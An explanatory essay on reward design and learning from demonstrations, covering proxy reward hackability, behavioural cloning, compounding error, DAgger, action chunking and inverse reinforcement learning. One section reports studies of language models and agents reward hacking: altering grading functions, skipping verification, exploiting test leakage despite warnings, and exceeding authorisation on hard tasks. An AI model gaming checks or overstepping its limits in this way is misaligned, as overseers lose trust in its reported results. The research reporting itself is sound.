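Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If policies can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. The reason is that a policy's average total is a weighted sum:

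J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less if γ is below 1. We can picture each policy as a point on a map and each reward as an even slope across it. If two slopes point in different directions, someone can always find a way to walk that goes up one and down the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, because there is still room to walk in every direction. If there are only finitely many policies, as when the robot never acts at random, some useful proxies are safe.

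The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Its standard is also very strict, since one bad pair anywhere makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning program would ever find that pair. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue this. They add that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. The theorem therefore shows that almost no simplified reward is guaranteed to be unhackable, but it does not show that most of them will fail.

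*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. Given a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward. Demonstrations can supply the base policy even when the reward is hand-written. Cornelisse and colleagues did something similar when they used half an hour of human driving data to penalise their cars for departing from how humans drive.

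### Tasks that no reward can express

Skalse and colleagues assume that a true reward exists to be approximated. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask whether one always does. They consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

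A smaller version of another of their examples shows why. A robot passes two lamps and should switch on exactly one. When it reaches the second lamp, it cannot tell what it did at the first. Let the rewards be a for switching on the first lamp and b for leaving it off, and c and d for the same choices at the second.

- The acceptable totals are a + d and b + c.
- The unacceptable totals are a + c (both on) and b + d (both off).

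The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, as do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals cannot both be higher than the unacceptable ones.

In practice this is less of a problem than it seems. The designer could get acceptable behaviour by rewarding the robot for switching on the first lamp and leaving the second off, though she still could not express that either lamp will do. Alternatively, she could remove the difficulty by letting the state record whether the first lamp is on. Choosing what to record is harder for a task like showing courtesy in traffic, which may depend on who arrived first and who has already let someone through. The designer would have to know which parts of the past matter.

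Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that efficiently finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports if none does. It compares the acceptable policies with others that differ from them in a single action, then solves the inequalities that a reward must satisfy. Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and rewards, and a fixed discount factor, and they do not consider how easily a program could learn from the reward.

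The designer must give the algorithm a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Someone who cannot state how to do a task can't write that list, though she may be able to demonstrate one or two of the policies on it.

### Language models that raise the score

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, and users ask these models to improve scores such as the number of tests a program passes. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, found that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the scores on some of METR's tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR's staff first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found many more cases. The first search had missed many of these because the attempts to cheat had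 failed and so had not earned high scores.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function used in grading. Each model took a shortcut in between 0 and 13.9 per cent of its runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, while the related DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that training on rewards encourages hacking, though the comparison covers only one family of models. Simple changes that closed loopholes cut the rate by 88 per cent, and the models completed just as many tasks.

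Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *BAITBENCH*. They asked seven AI agents to build prediction programs and judged that 57.1 per cent of the runs involved reward hacking. In one task, each row of data belonged to a particular user or device, and the number to be predicted included an offset unique to that user or device. The same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could raise its public score by looking up the offsets, but this was useless on a hidden test with new users or devices. Agents looked up the offsets in 82.5 per cent of runs.

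Whether this is cheating depends on what the agent's employer wants. A company that will keep serving the same users would want the program to look up their offsets, and in half the runs the instructions contained no rule against it. In the other half, Prasad and colleagues added an explicit warning against shortcuts of this kind, but the overall rate of shortcuts fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 improved a lot, from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Most of the agents still pursued the score after the researchers had stated the missing part of the goal.

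Software tests have a similar weakness. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

These rates do not give a general figure for how often language models cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, advises against pooling the results, because the tests offer different shortcuts and count different things as hacking. The rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks exceed their authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and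 GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures overstepping limits, not exploiting a score, but it suggests that results from early 2026 may not describe the newest models.

### Rubrics and rewards that models draft

Developers have begun to use rubrics for work that no program can check. A professional lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. A language model then marks the answer, and the share of points the answer earns becomes the reward. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to build HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice with more than 48,000 rubric criteria for 5,000 conversations. Also in 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as rewards to train models in medicine and science. Language models wrote most of these rubrics, using reference answers to represent expert knowledge. This training produced better results than having a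 language model give each answer an overall mark.

A rubric has an advantage over a general formula because the doctor can think about one patient at a time. Writing one is more like answering the probing questions that helped surgeons remember steps than like explaining medicine. But Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss part of what people reward, especially in fiction. A model trained on a rubric can get worse at the missing part without losing points.

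Rewards learned from data can go wrong in stranger ways, by favoring features that a designer would never have listed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, an institute that campaigns about the dangers of AI, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed. One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The language models in training learned to mention them, and so did further models that OpenAI trained on some of their output.

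Language models can also write the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs that use a model to propose several rewards as code, train a policy on each, and revise the code based on the results. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button, and the resulting success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. The rewards these programs find typically lead to much higher scores than hand-written ones. But only four of the 30 refinements the researchers tested clearly helped, and the programs mostly do the same trial and error that Booth and colleagues watched people do, but faster.

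A high score still did not guarantee the behaviour people had in mind. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers rated videos of the robots and found all nine unnatural. To check that the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote a policy by hand that made the humanoid hop along facing backwards, and it earned a similar reward. In another simulation, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

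There were only two raters, and both co-wrote the study, but these results would be hard to mistake for good walking or good nursing. The raters also agreed more on whether a robot had done its task (correlation 0.83) than on whether it had done it naturally (0.54). Perhaps the way someone does a task is harder to specify because people agree on it less.

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen and Gombolay, 2024) divides the designer's work between words and demonstrations. A language model drafts the reward function's features from a description of the task and images of it being performed. The program then infers the weights from the demonstrated behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, this raised success by 42.3 per cent over earlier methods. The division fits Michie's finding that specialists could easily name the measurements that mattered.

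### Goals that a machine can check exactly

Go has none of these problems, because the rules define winning and winning is what the player wants. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, without seeing any human games. The researchers also trained a similar network to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but after less than a day of training AlphaGo Zero could beat it. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

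Strong players did not need to explain their moves or demonstrate them. Copying strong players was the better method only for predicting human moves.

Mathematical proof is similar, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. A program can then earn a reward only when the checker accepts its proof. In 2026 AI systems found computer-checked proofs for problems that had been open for decades. No one could have demonstrated those proofs, because no one had them. The systems did learn a great deal from mathematics that people had written, but those examples did not have to include the method that solved the problem.

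Someone still has to state the theorem correctly in Lean. If a definition contains a mistake, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But a mathematician can look for this mistake by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

### When the procedure cannot be stated

If a machine can check the result, an expert's inability to explain her method is a weak reason to record her. For example, a sensor can detect a fall from a bicycle, and a simulated robot can learn to ride by trial and error, falling a million times without hurting anyone.

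The case for recording an expert cyclist is stronger when the goal is also hard to write down. A reward for arriving without a fall does not cover courtesy in traffic. A designer would find such omissions one at a time, by watching the robot misbehave, and might tune each term she adds to the reward to suit one learning program. A recording of a considerate cyclist contains many courteous habits from the start, including some that neither the cyclist nor the designer would have thought to mention.

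Many tasks have some parts that a machine can check and others that it can't. For these tasks, a designer can combine a short reward with recordings, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

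## Copying the expert's actions

The simplest way to use recordings is to train a program to predict what the expert did in each situation, then let its predictions drive the car or move the robot. This is behavioural cloning, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents as one of three foundational methods for learning from demonstrations. It has three steps:

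1. Record the expert. A computer logs the state s and the action a many times per run, which gives N pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ).
2. Fit a policy. From a set of possible policies Π, such as all the settings of a neural network, the program picks the one with the smallest average prediction error:

   π̂ = argmin over π in Π of (1/N) Σ ℓ(π, sᵢ, aᵢ)

3. Run the policy. It receives the current state and outputs an action, which changes the state, and the cycle repeats.

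The loss ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is. For a steering angle, it can be the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles. For a choice between separate actions, it is usually the log loss, −ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ). If the driver braked, the log loss is about 0.1 when the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave braking a probability of 0.1.

The formula contains only recorded states and actions, so nobody has to write down a procedure or a reward. It defines success as agreement with the expert and includes no information about what the actions are for.

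### A tool for tacit skill

ALVINN learned to steer this way in 1988. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit Donald Michie with proposing the method and naming it behavioural cloning. He wanted a way around experts' inability to state their rules. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, call real-time control skills such as flying "ordinarily tacit".

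Michie and two colleagues first tried the method in 1990, to balance a pole on a cart. Sammut (1996) reviews this and later experiments in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*. Rather than ask people to explain, Sammut writes, "we ask to be shown how".

These researchers wanted cloning to give them both a working controller and a description of the skill that the expert could not provide. They therefore chose learning programs that produce readable rules, which they hoped would help to explain the skill and train beginners.

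### Learning to fly

The best-known early experiment is *Learning to Fly* (1992), by Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along the same route, from take-off through two turns to a landing. The simulator logged up to 1,000 control actions per flight, or about 90,000 in all. With each action, it stored the aircraft's speed, altitude, angles and distance from the runway as they had been a moment earlier, to allow for the pilot's reaction time.

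The researchers divided the route into seven stages and trained on one pilot at a time, because people fly differently. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle, while another does it by tilting the nose up and down. For each stage, a program called C4.5 built four decision trees, which are nested sets of yes-or-no tests. The trees controlled the elevators (which tilt the nose), the rollers (which bank the wings), the thrust and the flaps.

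One pilot's elevator tree for take-off held the stick level if the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise pulled back hard once the aircraft was moving. The nose still rose to about 11 degrees, roughly as it did when the pilot flew, because the autopilot copied her delay as well as her actions. If asked for the rule, she might well have looked at the instruments and said 11 degrees, whereas the program found the angle at which she acted, which is harder to notice.

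Other rules made less sense. One set the thrust according to the airspeed, although thrust produces airspeed. The two are correlated in flight logs, so a program that only has to predict the throttle can do well by inferring it from the speed. Researchers later named this mistake causal confusion.

The log also left out a visual cue the pilots had used, the position of their aiming point in view. The researchers had advised them to pick this point near the start of the runway and keep flying towards it. In principle a program could work out the angle down to the point from the logged altitude and distance, but the angle depends on the ratio of the two, and a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate a ratio with many small steps.

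The researchers also had to specify a good deal by hand. They chose what to log, where each stage began and the length of the reaction delay. Sammut admits that nobody can tell from a log which event a pilot was responding to. They wrote filters to remove the in-between positions of a moving stick, which would otherwise have swamped the data, and grouped the control settings into ranges. Ordinary hand-written code controlled when the system moved from one stage to the next.

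Finally, they simplified each tree step by step until the aircraft could no longer fly properly, then kept the smallest version that worked. This requires a way to tell whether a flight has succeeded. The pilots' tacit skill came from the recordings, but the designers supplied much of what a pilot could have stated, such as the plan, the instruments that matter, and what counts as a landing.

### Better than the pilot, within limits

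The autopilots flew more smoothly than the people they had learned from. Michie's group had already seen this with the pole and cart and called it the "clean-up effect". A flight log contains slips, moments of inattention and the corrections that follow them. These vary from flight to flight, so the simplified rules leave them out and keep what the pilot usually does. The same effect probably helps explain why formulas outperformed the clinical psychologists they imitated.

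Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, measured the effect on a level left turn in a simulated F-16 fighter. Camacho flew the turn 90 times. They trained on half of the flights, using two tree-building programs, C4.5 and CART, and compared how far each pilot strayed from the target values:

| Pilot | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
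|---|---|---|---|
| Camacho | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Clone built with CART | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |
| Clone built with C4.5 | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |

The CART clone was steadier than the pilot it copied on all three measures, and the C4.5 clone was steadier on two. The comparison slightly favours the clones because they did not rely on imitation alone. The designers also gave them the target values and the deviation from the target altitude as inputs. The pilot was one of the researchers, and the test covered a single manoeuvre.

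Clones did well in other jobs too. Sammut describes one that learned to assign workers in a telephone factory from a human scheduler's decisions over 200 shifts. On 25 simulated shifts, it achieved better throughput than a conventional optimising program and did at least as well as the scheduler. In another experiment, volunteers learned to operate a simulated container crane, whose load swings on a rope. Half of them saw a picture of the crane. The others saw only dials and did not know that they were controlling a crane, yet they became just as good. Clones of these operators outperformed them.

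But these results held only in familiar conditions. The crane clones failed if the starting position varied much or something disturbed the load, and the flight clones had the same weakness. Camacho and Brazdil report that the F-16 autopilots in Michie and Camacho's 1994 experiments also lacked robustness.

Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, attribute the weakness of clones to their lack of a goal. A pilot who sees she is too low knows that she has to climb, and can add thrust or raise the nose. A clone has only a set of links from situations to actions, so it can fail completely in a situation that no link covers.

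The recordings also contained few examples of how to return to the right altitude and heading, because a pilot who has reached them in calm air has nothing left to do. In 1994 a researcher named Arentz added random turbulence to the flight simulator during demonstrations, so the pilots had to keep correcting the aircraft. The clones trained on these flights coped much better with changing conditions.

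### How small mistakes grow

In Camacho and Brazdil's experiments, a third learning program produced rules that predicted the pilot's control movements slightly more accurately than the CART trees did, but the resulting autopilot could not complete all 90 flights. Its equations produced extreme commands when the aircraft strayed outside the range of the recordings. The researchers had measured prediction error on the pilot's flights, which did not include those situations.

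If a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A mistake does more harm if it makes later ones more likely. For example, a car that drifts towards the kerb is in a position that a good driver seldom gets into, so the policy has few or no examples to follow. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

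In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is wrong too. With an error rate of ε per step, the probability of having gone wrong by step t is at most εt. Adding this up over a task of T steps gives the expected number of wrong actions:

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2 at most.

The average number of wrong actions grows roughly with the square of T, the number of steps in a run. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a run of 100 steps contains about 5 wrong actions on average, and a run of 200 steps contains about 19.

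Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into a general guarantee. If each step of the task costs between 0 and 1, then

cost(π̂) ≤ cost(π*) + εT²,

where π* is the expert's policy and ε is how often the clone disagrees with the expert in states that the expert visits. On some tasks a clone really does this badly, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the task or the learner.

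### Asking the expert again

More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. Extra laps by the human driver did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., programs trained to copy the expert often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never included Mario standing right in front of one.

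DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. That policy then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken. The program adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and lets that policy drive next. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

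The guarantee becomes

cost(π̂) ≤ cost(π*) + uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate in states that the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

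In the racing game, each round added one lap of data. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. In Mario, ordinary cloning stopped improving, while DAgger kept improving and reached about 3,000 units on stages about 4,250 units long. Letting the expert take control part of the time in early rounds helped slightly, because otherwise the program collected many examples of Mario standing in the same place.

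DAgger, however, is awkward for the kind of skill Michie had in mind. It requires a person to choose an action in a situation she did not create, without feeling the effect of her choice. This works for a joystick and a picture of a race track, but a cyclist who sees a photograph of a bicycle leaning too far may have no idea how she would turn the handlebars, even though she would do it correctly while riding. DAgger also involves running a half-trained policy to find out where it goes wrong, which can be dangerous in a real car.

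### When a longer task is no harder

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for length can disappear altogether. Their result needs four conditions:

- The set of policies Π includes the expert's own policy.
- One policy covers every step, instead of a separate one for each.
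- Training uses the log loss.
- The reward for the whole task cannot exceed some number R, however long the task is.

The clone's expected shortfall in reward is then at most about R × ln|Π| / n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. This bound does not explicitly depend on the length T.

The reasoning is simplest when the expert always does the same thing in the same state. If a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction ρ of all runs, the probability that it agrees with all n demonstrations is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, we can be 99 per cent sure that any candidate that fits all the demonstrations will depart from the expert in fewer than 2 per cent of runs. This bound does not depend on the number of steps in a run.

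This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per step as given. A longer demonstration gives more chances to reveal that a policy is wrong, so for the same number of demonstrations, the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a reward, R is proportional to T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. It grows in proportion to T² again if the program has to learn a separate policy for each step.

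Foster and colleagues confirmed the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Their experts were trained programs, though, which makes it easy to meet the condition that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), a study of learners that see only part of the situation, found that the errors of cloned policies did grow strongly with the length of the task. It concludes that these errors may come mainly from the learner's inability to represent the expert, rather than from too little data.

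Human experts are likely to break this condition. The pilots in *Learning to Fly* followed an aiming point that the decision trees could not reproduce exactly, and recording more flights would not have fixed this. The new theory is therefore encouraging mainly when the recording contains everything the expert responds to.

### Actions that are never exactly right

The argument about ruling out candidates also assumes that a policy can match the expert's actions exactly. This is possible for chess moves and for the next word in a text, which is why researchers also study language models as a form of imitation learning. It isn't possible for steering angles, because a predicted angle is always slightly off.

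Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that continuous actions can make compounding error far worse. This can happen even when the system seems easy to control because small disturbances die away by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. On some tasks of this kind, any smooth, predictable clone makes larger errors than it does on the expert's recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a clone's reactions enlarge a deviation by 10 per cent at each step, an error of one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

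The proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the recordings. The expert's reactions in one system would destabilise the other. A clone that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitating the expert. A clone that imitates the expert has to guess how strongly to react, and in one of the systems its corrections make matters worse. The result applies to every method that learns only from the recordings, including ones that infer a reward from them.

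The problem is worse for systems that do not settle down by themselves, such as a bicycle at walking pace. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for these systems, no method that learns only from expert recordings can rule out exponential error. These are worst cases, and their paper also identifies ways to avoid them. Plain cloning works with little compounding of error if the expert's runs are varied enough. More complicated policies can also avoid the result for stable systems.

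One such policy uses *action chunking*. It looks at the current state, predicts the next several actions, and carries them all out before it looks again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why a robot can do better by looking less often. In a stable system, the danger comes from the clone's own imperfect reactions. The clone does not react during a chunk, so disturbances have time to fade. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to the position the policy sets.

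For systems that are not stable, they recommend adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some demonstrations and recording how she responds. Arentz did something similar with turbulence in 1994, but this version comes with a proof that it prevents exponential error. It also avoids DAgger's rounds of questions. On a simulated humanoid, simple random noise was more reliable than DAgger.

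Rounding continuous actions to a limited number of values, as C4.5 required, is also common, especially in robot policies built like language models. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the rounding error grows only polynomially with task length if the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth.

Researchers still disagree about why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares it with a policy that predicts one action at a time from an older state. In theory, this delayed policy reduces compounding error by exactly as much as chunking does. For smooth, deterministic systems in general, the worst-case error still grows exponentially with the number of steps T, but chunking slows the growth from 2^T to (k + 1)^(T/k), where k is the number of actions per chunk.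 For 100 steps and chunks of ten, chunking reduces the factor from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested the explanation that chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding error. If that were right, more training data should make chunking unnecessary. Extra data made only a modest difference, and compounding error clearly affected the results only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. The results depended more on whether the expert's actions were determined by the current state alone. People's actions usually aren't, because people pause or continue movements they have already decided on. A single camera image does not show what movement someone was in the middle of, and a policy that commits to a whole movement depends less on that information.

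### Robots that learn from demonstrations alone

Chunking became popular after a 2023 experiment at Stanford University, in which Tony Zhao and colleagues trained a pair of inexpensive robot arms on delicate tasks. For most tasks, a person moved a matching pair of arms to record 50 demonstrations, or 10 to 20 minutes of data. The robot put a battery into a remote control in 96 per cent of attempts and opened a small lidded cup in 84 per cent, but threaded a cable tie in only 20 per cent. In simulation, predicting 100 actions at a time instead of one raised the average success rate from 1 to 44 per cent.

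Many robot policies now also generate their actions the way image generators produce pictures, by refining random numbers in several steps into a sequence of movements that suits the scene. If half of the demonstrators go round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error goes straight into it, but a generative policy can choose one side. The theory of Simchowitz and colleagues suggests that such policies may help even when there is only one good way to do the task. In their simulations, a generative policy drifted less than an ordinary clone, and adding chunks reduced the drift further.

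The amount of training data varies widely. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its 2024 model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations. The model's 2025 successor, π0.5, was trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile household robots and a much larger amount of other data, and it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. In November 2025 another company, Generalist, reported that it had collected 270,000 hours of data.

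Physical Intelligence trained π0 first on a broad mixture of data, then on carefully selected demonstrations. Its researchers explained that polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they teach a robot little about recovery. Programs trained to copy pilots flying in calm air had also learned little about recovery.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics, a robot trained on between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations of each of six long tasks, such as folding an origami fox, succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts on average. It succeeded every time at packing a lunch box, which takes more than two minutes. For seven of eight shorter tasks, 100 demonstrations or fewer were enough for a success rate above 70 per cent.

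These figures come from the laboratories that built the robots, which also chose the tasks and decided what counted as success. Many are based on few attempts. The Stanford group tried each real task 25 times, so a measured success rate of 84 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 65 and 94 per cent. The Toyota Research Institute took more care in 2025, with 1,800 real test runs in which the evaluators did not know which policy they were watching. Policies first trained on about 1,700 hours of varied data needed a third to a fifth as many demonstrations of a new task as policies trained from scratch.

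Long tasks remain difficult in practice, even if they are feasible in theory. A robot that completes each stage of a chore 95 per cent of the time will finish ten stages in a row only 60 per cent of the time, unless it can notice a failure and try again. Demonstrators rarely show how to recover from a failure, because they rarely fail. Some laboratories now train the robot by trial and error after cloning.

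## Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

Learning by trial and error needs a reward function. When nobody can write one, it may be possible to infer it from the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

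Inferring the goal is attractive because a goal can still guide behaviour when circumstances change. If a road closes, copying a commuter's usual turns no longer helps, but a program that has inferred what she wants from a route can plan another one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present this as an assumption on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. The claim is easy to accept for Go but less obvious for courtesy in traffic, where a full statement of the goal might itself be very long.

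### What a commuter's choices reveal

Suppose a commuter can take a 10-minute route with two risky junctions or a 14-minute route with one, and she takes the 14-minute route. When roadworks lengthen this quieter route to 18 minutes, she switches to the faster one. Assume that she wants the lowest cost, where

cost = minutes + c × risky junctions

and c is the number of extra minutes she would accept to avoid one junction. Her two choices put limits on c:

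- On an ordinary morning, 14 + c < 10 + 2c, so c is more than 4.
- During the roadworks, 18 + c > 10 + 2c, so c is less than 8.

She therefore treats a risky junction as equivalent to between 4 and 8 minutes of driving. She may never have put a number on it, and she might give a wrong one if asked. The estimate also applies to roads she has never used. A 17-minute route with no risky junctions would suit her better than either of her usual routes, for any value in that range.

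This reasoning assumes that she knows how long each route takes, cares only about minutes and junctions, and picks the best option. Most difficulties with inverse reinforcement learning come from assumptions like these.

### Matching an expert without knowing her weights

Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not think they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They remarked that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness", which is hard to express as a function of the car's position and speed.

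Their method, apprenticeship learning, uses the same weighted sum of features as many hand-written rewards, R(s) = w · φ(s), but nobody knows the weights w. The designer only lists the features φ, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the right-hand lane. The program then measures how much of each feature a policy produces over time. These totals are the policy's *feature expectations*:

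μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where E means the average over many runs. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results gives the policy's average total reward, w · μ(π).

If a learned policy π̂ has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(π̂) − w · μ(π*)| ≤ ε

for every set of weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. So a car that crashes as rarely as the expert, and spends as much time in each lane, earns about the same reward as she does, however she weighs crashes against lanes. In the commuter's case, two ways of choosing routes that have the same average minutes and the same average number of junctions cost her the same whether c is 5 or 7.

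The program finds such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The designer can then choose a policy from the collection, or the program can switch between several of them at random so that the average matches the expert. In theory, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. In a test on a 128 by 128 grid with hidden rewards, the method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

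Abbeel and Ng also tried the method in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The program imitated all five. On the collision measure, the nasty human driver scored 0.117 and the program 0.133, while both scored almost zero in the nice style. Bad driving was a good test because a program with a built-in standard of good driving would have failed to imitate it. But the researchers picked each final policy by looking at the results of 30 rounds, and the car's speed was fixed.

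The guarantee covers the policy's performance but not the reward weights. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, so any crashes were incidental. The program inferred a reward with a large weight on the middle lane (0.81) but also a small positive weight on collisions (0.009). This did no harm in the simulator, where the program drove much as the person had. On a single-lane road, however, the lane weights would no longer affect any decision, while the small reward for collisions might. A reward inferred for use elsewhere needs the right weights, which matching feature expectations does not ensure.

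### Experts who are not consistent

People do not always choose what is best for them. If the commuter takes the faster route on some ordinary mornings and the quieter one on others, no single value of c makes all her choices the best ones, except the value at which the routes are exactly equal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by assuming that better trajectories are more likely but not certain:

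P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(τ) counts the features along a trajectory τ, such as minutes and junctions, and θ gives each feature's weight. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many patterns of choice would give the same average number of minutes and junctions as the demonstrations. The principle selects the pattern that adds no further preferences, and that pattern has this form. To find the weights, the program repeatedly compares the expert's average feature counts with the ones its current weights predict:

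adjustment to θ ∝ (expert's average f) − (predicted average f)

When the two match, the program stops. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies here too.

Suppose the commuter takes the quieter route on 73 per cent of ordinary mornings and 27 per cent of roadworks mornings. Weights of −0.5 per minute and −3 per junction fit these figures. On an ordinary morning, the quieter route scores −0.5 × 14 − 3 = −10 and the faster one scores −0.5 × 10 − 6 = −11. This one-point advantage makes her 2.7 times as likely to take the quieter route, which is 73 per cent. During the roadworks the quieter route scores −12, and the odds reverse. She therefore treats a junction as being as bad as 3 / 0.5 = 6 extra minutes. Her inconsistency narrows the range of 4 to 8 minutes to a single figure, because how often she picks each route shows how much she prefers one to the other. But this holds only if the formula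 correctly describes how she makes mistakes.

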